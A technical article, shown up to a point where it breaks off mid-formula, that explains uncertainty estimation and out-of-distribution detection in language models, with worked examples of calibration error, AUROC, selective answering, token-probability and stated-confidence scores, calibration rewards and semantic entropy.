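# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in open-weight language models

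## Uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and levels of access to a model

Uncertainty estimation assigns each of a language model's answers a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that differ from the model's training text. Researchers often study both on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. These weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves.

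A language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, imagine two models that are each right 90 percent of the time. If only one of them has low confidence on its mistakes, only its users know which tenth of the answers to check. The researchers also reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no measurement of whether confidence matched accuracy.

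### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. The vector for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the hidden state after layer ℓ as

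h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into token probabilities, which sum to one. After "The capital of Scotland is", a model might give 0.90 to "Edinburgh" and 0.04 to "Glasgow" (invented figures), with the rest spread thinly over the other tokens.

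A decoding program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, for instance, draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, such as 90 percent. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, sampling without this cutoff continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing the temperature in effect means using another language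 model. Any probability a researcher reports therefore depends on the settings.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 give 0.684. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they multiply more factors, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, here 0.881. The inverse of that figure, 1.135, is the perplexity, which equals the exponential of the average negative log token probability. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the tokens in a text.

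A model's token probabilities do not directly give the probability that its answer is *true*. For example, "It is Edinburgh" and "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" express the same answer, but the answer's probability is split between the two strings. A model may also state its confidence in words ("I am 80 percent sure"). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that this stated confidence can be well calibrated when the token probabilities are not, or the reverse.

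### Wrong answers, missing knowledge and unfamiliar inputs

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether an answer is wrong, whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and whether the input is unlike the training data.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give an example of a question that produces it: which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*? The answer is settled, but few texts mention it, and if it appeared too rarely in a model's training data, the model may spread its probability over several stations.

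Aleatoric uncertainty is variation inherent in the question or the data, which more data could not remove. The standard example is a fair coin toss, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses for language models too, since no extra training text can improve on a forecast of 50 percent. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler and getting readings that vary. Another of Valdenegro-Toro's examples is a classifier trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It fails on many cats, but this uncertainty is not aleatoric, because more cat pictures would reduce it.

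*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model can have the answer and still vary its replies, because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally good. Varied replies are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the answer until someone has accounted for differences in wording. Retrieval or further training can supply a missing fact, but neither can reduce uncertainty about a random outcome such as a coin toss.

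The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question to two plausible models, one that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among plausible models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many plausible models remain. If it is defined as distance from the training data, it depends on how much data lay nearby. Conversation blurs the distinction further, because the uncertainty in an ambiguous question seems irreducible until the model asks the user what they meant.

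Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about which label fits an input is a different quantity from uncertainty about where the input came from. They describe an image classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may label an unfamiliar input, such as a picture of a dog, "truck" with high confidence, because nothing in its training required it to learn features that set dogs apart. It can also be uncertain about a photograph from the collection it was trained on, if the photograph contains both a truck and a car.

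Neither a model's uncertainty nor the unfamiliarity of its input shows whether its answer is wrong. A model can repeat a misconception that appeared often in its training text, and it can correctly solve a sum written in an unusual format.

### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty or confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 should be correct. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank wrong answers as less certain than right ones.

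An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A model answers ten questions, six of them correctly.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

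ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

With bins 0.2 wide, A to D fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.92 and their accuracy 0.75, a gap of 0.17. E to G average 0.70 with two out of three right, a gap of 0.033. H to J average 0.50 with one out of three right, a gap of 0.167. So

ECE = 0.4 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.128.

The choice of bins strongly affects the ECE in a sample this small. With bins 0.1 wide, the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.26, about double the previous value.

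The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose that six of ten answers, A to J, are right and four (C, G, H and J) are wrong, which makes 24 pairs. A and B each have higher confidence than all four wrong answers. D, E and F each beat every wrong answer except C, and I beats only J. That is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 18 wins, so AUROC is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75.

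If every confidence in the table were 0.6, the model's average accuracy, all ten answers would land in one bin where average confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE would be exactly zero. But all 24 pairs would be ties. A tie counts as half a win (a convention stated in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026)), so the AUROC would be 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. The score would have perfect calibration as measured by ECE, but it couldn't help a user tell wrong answers from right ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove the same result in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* for a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

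They add that calibration depends on both the score and the set of questions. A constant score of 0.6 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on a set where the model gets 60 percent right, but an ECE of 0.3 on a harder set where it gets only 30 percent right.

A score can also rank answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If the right answers all had confidence 0.15 and the wrong ones 0.05, AUROC would be 1.0, but the ECE with the wider bins would be 0.49. A developer can often correct this by rescaling the confidences on questions with known answers. Rescaling can't fix the constant score, because it gives every answer the same confidence and so doesn't rank them.

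One common measure, the Brier score, depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The Brier score is 0.209 for the scores in the table and 0.24 for the constant, so the more informative score does better here despite its worse calibration.

### Choosing when to answer

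Someone who deploys a model usually wants it to answer when its confidence is above some threshold and abstain otherwise, which is called selective generation. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes such a rule by its coverage (the share of questions answered) and its selective risk (the average loss on those questions, which here is the error rate). Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a risk-coverage curve.

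In the example, the model gets 40 percent of its answers wrong if it answers every question. If it answers only the six it is most confident about, one in six is wrong, or 17 percent, but it withholds one right answer, I. Reducing coverage further raises the error rate at first. At 30 percent coverage the model answers A, B and C, and C is wrong, so the error rate is one in three. It reaches zero only at 20 percent coverage. The constant score doesn't rank the questions, so the model can only drop them at random, and the expected error rate stays at 40 percent at every level of coverage.

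The number of correct answers a model withholds when it abstains depends on discrimination, meaning how well its uncertainty score separates correct answers from errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5 percent, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28 percent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. Their review of published results on factual questions found most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. The loss for a particular model may differ from the simulation, but the results show that even with an AUROC of 0.8, reaching a low error rate can mean withholding a large share of correct answers.

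OOD research often reports FPR95 instead, which is the share of negatives that a detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the positives (OOD inputs, or wrong answers). Lower is better. In the table, catching 95 percent of the four wrong answers means catching all four, so the threshold has to be just above C's 0.91. That threshold also flags D, E, F and I, which are four of the six right answers. The FPR95 is therefore 67 percent, and most of that comes from one confident wrong answer, C.

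A detector that carries no information has an FPR95 of about 0.95, not 0.5, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. Authors also differ on which class counts as positive. Li and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95 percent of *familiar* inputs and measure the share of unfamiliar ones that are also kept. They tested BART, an older language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs (MultiNLI) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On two other collections, SNLI and QNLI, uncertainty scores gave rates above 0.95 and 0.92, about what random numbers would achieve. The scores therefore did very poorly at detecting a new source, but this is little evidence of how well they detect errors. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so BART's confidence there may often have been justified.

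### Levels of access

Which scores a researcher can compute depends on how much of the model is open to inspection.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The text of the replies | Asking for a stated confidence; comparing repeated answers |
| Grey-box | Text and token probabilities | Scoring an answer by its probability or perplexity |
| White-box | Activations and weights as well | Training a probe on hidden states; altering or retraining the model |
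| Training data | The corpus itself | Comparing an input directly with the training text |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it runs, including hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, here to predict whether an answer is wrong.

Authors use "grey-box" and "white-box" differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts access to some activations as grey-box, and puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classes everything beyond the text as white-box. A "white-box method" in that survey may therefore need only token probabilities, which a company could supply without releasing any weights.

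An open-weight release gives white-box access, because anyone who downloads the model runs every step of the computation and can save any intermediate result. The release does not necessarily include the training data, though open-data models such as OLMo 2 and RedPajama-INCITE come with a public corpus. For other open-weight models, a researcher who wants to know whether an input resembles the training text must either guess what that text was or fine-tune the model (train it further) on a known dataset and use that dataset as the reference.

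### Five views of where the evidence lies

Researchers disagree about where to look for signs of error, and five views have each produced their own methods. The first is that the output is enough, because token probabilities, or a confidence that the model states on request, already track correctness. Researchers who hold the second view distrust a single reply and sample several, expecting a model that lacks a fact to give answers that differ in meaning. The third view, held by those who train probes, is that hidden states contain information about errors that is lost when the model converts its final vector into a token. The fourth, a Bayesian view, is that all of these methods rely on one set of weights, and that only comparing several plausible sets, using an entropy formula, can distinguish ignorance from a question with many good answers. The fifth view sets the model's confidence aside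 and compares the input with the training data. The views differ most clearly on wrong answers that a model gives with high probability in sample after sample. Neither probability nor consistency reveals these errors. If the other three views are right, the errors should still be detectable from the hidden states, the answers of differently trained copies, or the input's distance from the training data.

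## The view that a model's output already shows how sure it is

The first view has practical advantages. Token probabilities and stated confidence both come from a single answer, and neither needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Sampling takes more computation. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers generated.

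Pre-training also gives a reason to expect accurate probabilities. At each position in the training text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose "Edinburgh" follows a certain phrase 70 percent of the time. A model that gives it probability q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.76 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.61 at q = 0.7, which is the minimum. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, meaning that the true probability gets the best expected score.

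*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. If a base model, trained only on next-token prediction, is right just 60 percent of the time on questions where it puts 70 percent of its probability on one meaning, then lowering the probability of every phrasing of the favoured answer on those questions would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They then assume that training finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. This one should be easy if the model can predict from the question alone which answer it is about to give, since it has to start shifting probability at the first token. They prove only weaker versions of these later steps.

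The experiments fit the theory well. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics, because their most common answer was usually right but often only slightly more common than the next. The theory allows for this failure, because a model can't predict an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

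### Scores from a single answer

Let p_t be the probability of the t-th token of an answer, given the question and the tokens before it, and let T be the number of tokens. Besides perplexity, the usual scores are:

- sequence log-probability = Σ log p_t
- length-normalised log-probability = (1/T) Σ log p_t
- mean token entropy = (1/T) Σ H_t, where H_t = −Σ p log p over every token the model could have written at position t.

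The entropy accounts for the alternative tokens at each position, while the other scores use only the tokens the model wrote. Suppose someone asks which river runs through Vienna, and a model answers "The Danube".

| Token written | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | Danube 0.35, It 0.05 | 0.824 |
| Danube | 0.95 | Rhine 0.05 | 0.199 |
| (end of answer) | 0.90 | River 0.10 | 0.325 |

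The sequence log-probability is −0.511 − 0.051 − 0.105 = −0.667, which corresponds to a probability of 0.513. The mean over the three tokens is −0.222, so the perplexity is exp(0.222) = 1.249. The mean token entropy is 0.449.

All of these figures make the model look less sure of the river than it is. Suppose that "Danube" as a first word always ends the answer, and that "It" always leads to "It is the Danube". The fact then has four phrasings:

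| Complete answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| The Danube | 0.513 |
| Danube | 0.350 |
| The Danube River | 0.057 |
| It is the Danube | 0.050 |
| The Rhine | 0.030 |

The model assigns a total probability of 0.97 to answers that name the Danube, but only 0.513 to the string it wrote. Most of the entropy comes from the first token, where the only choice is how to begin the sentence.

Length normalisation can hide a doubtful word. If an answer has nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one name at 0.30, the average works out at a reassuring 0.93 per token. Zhu and colleagues describe this as dilution of the few tokens on which correctness depends. (Perplexity has a separate use as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, where researchers compute it on the prompt.)

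Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared such scores on five open-weight models and three sets of short factual questions. Averaged over the fifteen combinations, the log-probability of the most likely answer had an AUROC of 0.715 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Normalising the log-probability by length lowered the average AUROC to 0.646 on these short answers.

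Their own method looks at several whole answers. A beam search, which keeps the most promising partial answers at each step, produces ten candidates. The method discards those with a probability below a threshold and scores the remaining K, ordered from most to least probable, as

−log p_K − Σ p_i log(p_i / p_K).

This score is a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers. Each omitted answer is at most as probable as the K-th, so its −log p is at least −log p_K, which the formula uses instead. With K = 1, the score is the negative log-probability of the top answer.

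The average AUROC rose to 0.739, and the method came first in 11 of the 15 combinations. But about two thirds of the total gain over the plain log-probability came from Llama 2 13B on two datasets. Across the other 13 combinations, the gain averaged 0.009. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the threshold on about 100 questions with known answers for each combination, so the method loses some of the advantage of needing no labels.

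One of their examples suggests where some of the gain comes from. Gemma 7B correctly named John Quincy Adams as the sixth president of the United States, with probability 0.455. The beam search returned that name three times and the formula counted it each time, which lowered the uncertainty score from 0.79 to 0.40. Counting the name once would have raised the score to 1.36. In this example, repetition lowered the score, so the method was closer to measuring agreement between answers than its name suggests.

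### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Self-evaluation avoids the problem of phrasing by turning the judgement into a choice between two tokens. The prompt shows the model a question and its proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is

P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False)).

If the model gives 0.60 to "A" and 0.20 to "B", its confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum excludes the remaining 0.20, which went to irrelevant tokens. This method requires one more short pass through the model and access to token probabilities.

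*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) made the method well known with a study of Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

The models had more trouble judging their own answers. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50 percent and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on short answers. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers overall. However, Kadavath and colleagues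 warn that models tend to find their own samples plausible, so a model may also accept its own convincing mistakes.

### Confidence in numbers and in words

A user who sees only text can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 or to hedge when it is unsure. A program can read the number directly, but a person or a second model has to convert hedges such as "probably" into a score.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared these methods with token probabilities on 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. They requested a short explanation with suitable hedging, an answer letter and a numerical confidence in a single prompt, so all the scores referred to the same response. The token score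 was the length-normalised probability of the response. To score the hedging, they removed the numerical confidence and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how certain the response sounded.

These are some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: tokens / number / words | AUROC: tokens / number / words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 / 0.176 / 0.166 | 0.684 / 0.748 / 0.748 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.722 | 0.153 / 0.165 / 0.183 | 0.615 / 0.712 / 0.729 |
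| Qwen3 32B | 0.697 | 0.149 / 0.228 / 0.218 | 0.688 / 0.689 / 0.705 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.841 | 0.042 / 0.099 / 0.092 | 0.791 / 0.733 / 0.726 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 / 0.663 / 0.356 | 0.570 / 0.526 / 0.763 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that verbal hedges work best, with an average advantage of roughly 10 percent on both measures. The study's design may overstate that advantage. Qwen3 0.6B gets three quarters of the questions wrong, yet its hedges have the highest AUROC in the hedging column. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often fail to follow the instructions and that the judge gives such responses low confidence. Most of these responses are wrong, so the judge is partly detecting garbled text. The token-probability score is probably less informative than it could be, because it averages over the wording of the explanation when only the answer letter counts. Even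 so, token probabilities have the lowest ECE for the four larger models in the table.

### What post-training does to calibration

Before releasing a model as a finished product, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example responses, using the same loss as in pre-training. Many then use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. A reward for correctness is the same whether the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, so the argument from proper scoring no longer applies.

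Early evidence pointed to a loss of calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and post-trained models did about equally well on multiple-choice exams. Later researchers cite the report as evidence that reinforcement learning erodes calibration. Calibration still varied a great deal among the released models of that period. On medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93 percent were right, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

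A cleaner comparison uses several versions of one model. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after fine-tuning on examples, and after further training with DPO. The DPO version was by far the worst calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports the worst calibration after DPO.

Post-training can inflate a model's token probabilities while making them better at ranking answers. In Tao and colleagues' tables for the Qwen3 models, the ECE of the token probabilities got worse after post-training at all six sizes for which they tested a base version. At 8 billion parameters, for example, it went from 0.310 to 0.363. The AUROC of the same probabilities improved at five of the six sizes, and the ECE of the stated number improved at all six. These results don't match the paper's claim that post-training improved all the scores on the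 Qwen3 models.

Inflated probabilities are fairly easy to correct. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model to recalibrate a post-trained one without any labelled answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 21.2 to 7.0 percent. However, changing only the temperature does little to help confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and when each question has two options, it cannot change how the answers rank by confidence.

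### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to work through a problem at length before answering, complicate the picture. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 cases. On trivia questions, for instance, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for its non-reasoning version, with almost the same accuracy. (Two of the six models have identical figures throughout the main tables, which looks like a copying error, but the other four show the same pattern.)

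In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The models often gave confidence scores above 85 percent for wrong answers, and more reasoning effort made them more overconfident. Prompting them to check their first pass for flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Many of these findings are compatible, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning version and still be overconfident. But the studies disagree about the effect of longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues interrupted a single chain of reasoning at different points and found that calibration improved as it went on. Mei and colleagues instead set the level of effort in advance, which may explain some of the difference. The type of question also matters. *Thinking Out Loud*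 (2025) reports consistent gains on reasoning tasks but mixed results on factual ones, where small models fine-tuned on reasoning examples were often worse calibrated than ordinary ones.

Some of the apparent gain in calibration comes from higher accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' results, reasoning lowered the ECE of Qwen3 8B's stated confidence from 0.320 to 0.073, while accuracy rose from 0.587 to 0.840. If the model was overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which puts its average confidence at about 0.91 both with and without reasoning. The rise in accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers dropped responses with no readable answer, including those whose reasoning ran past the length limit, and those were probably for harder questions.

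### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewarding only correct answers damages calibration, developers can change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q, and reward it with

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. The model's average score is 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1.0. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the highest possible average score is p², which the model gets only when its stated confidence q equals p. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

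Not every proper score has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so the model would get a higher score by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The last two columns show averages across six other datasets.

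| Training or score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

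After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors. The new reward fixed this but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar datasets, which the correctness reward had made worse, though calibration there remained far from perfect. On the training task, the token probabilities had the highest AUROC of all, despite an ECE of 0.36.

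Later work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, uses confidence stated during the model's reasoning as well as confidence in the final answer.

### Does stated confidence bunch near certainty?

The main objection to stated confidence is that models use only a few values, most of them high. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B put more than 80 percent of its trivia answers in the bins centred on 85 and 95 percent. When most answers share two values, it is hard to pick out the least certain tenth and withhold them. Bunching can also make a score look better than it is. On multiple-choice tests, non-reasoning models tended to state 95 percent when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85 percent when they had to settle for the closest one. This raised their AUROC, but only because they could use the list of options as a clue to whether they were right.

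Defenders reply that training can change this bunching. A reasoning model built on the same Qwen base spread its confidence over a wider range, though rarely below 55 percent. Two papers from September 2026 find that adding a calibration reward isn't enough. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with such rewards, including Damani and colleagues' version, still assigned the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers. A low ECE does not rule this out, since even a constant confidence can have an ECE of zero.

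*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces, and a model whose stated values start out bunched together seldom produces others. The paper proposes additional fine-tuning in which the model learns to state a confidence for both right and wrong responses, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from the right ones. This trains the model to state low confidence without training it to repeat mistakes.

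*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* goes further and stops using written numbers. When a model writes its confidence as text, training can only reward the finished digits, which gives no direct signal about how to adjust the confidence. The paper's method, CREDO, computes confidence as a continuous quantity that training can adjust directly, and it had the best accuracy and calibration in the paper's tests on mathematics and code. The model can still report its own uncertainty along with one answer, but the method loses much of the convenience of stated confidence, which anyone can get from any chatbot by asking.

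## The view that uncertainty shows in disagreement between repeated answers

If a model has learned a fact, it should give that fact each time someone asks. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two prompts. A model has probably been trained on a lot of text about Messi, so after "Lionel Messi is a" it should give "footballer" a high probability, and nearly every random draw will include that word. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many continuations, so an invented detail is unlikely to come up twice. One draw might make Smith a carpenter and the next a judge.

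This test uses only text, so it works on chatbots that don't provide token probabilities. It doesn't require answers already marked right or wrong, or rely on a model's stated confidence.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for the errors this test should catch, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

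### Semantic entropy

A program that compares answers has to ignore differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (a natural language inference, or NLI, model) compares the answers in both directions, with the question attached. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other. "In March 1921" entails "in 1921", but not the reverse, so these would go into separate groups.
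3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c).
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In the earlier example about the river in Vienna, the model spread its probability over five strings, four of which named the Danube. The entropy is 1.13 over the strings but only 0.13 over their two meanings.

Without token probabilities, p(c) can simply be the share of samples in each group. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about when a bridge opened: seven say 1932, two say 1934 and one says 1930. The semantic entropy is

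−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave the same year, there would be one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be zero. Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open-weight models, with about 8,000 questions each from the TriviaQA and CoQA datasets. The models answered TriviaQA questions from memory and CoQA questions with a supporting paragraph. With ten answers per question from the largest model (30 billion parameters), the method had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 1.89 distinct answers to questions it got right and 3.89 to those it got wrong. A temperature of 0.5 worked best,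 because lower settings produced too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six newer open-weight models and five datasets, including biology questions and mathematical word problems. Over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses probabilities. They withheld some datasets' supporting passages because the models made too few errors with them. The results are therefore about recall from memory and are weaker evidence about questions on a supplied document.

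### Longer passages and partial agreement

Two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues handled this by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and generating questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim.

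SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, compares passages more directly. It samples 20 more passages from the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original by how strongly the new passages contradict it:

score = (1/N) Σ P(passage n contradicts the sentence).

If five of the 20 passages clearly contradict a sentence and the other 15 clearly support it, the score is 0.25. In another version, a language model judges whether each passage supports the sentence, answering yes or no. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had marked 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences in these passages as at least partly inaccurate, and the method detected these sentences considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

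Even short answers can agree in part. Asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, a model might answer "Olympia" once and "Greece" another time. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, therefore treat m sampled answers as points in a graph and connect each pair with a similarity w between 0 and 1, usually taken from an NLI model. The degree of an answer, D_j, is the sum of its similarities to all m answers, including itself. Their measure Deg is

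Deg = (1/m²) Σ (m − D_j),

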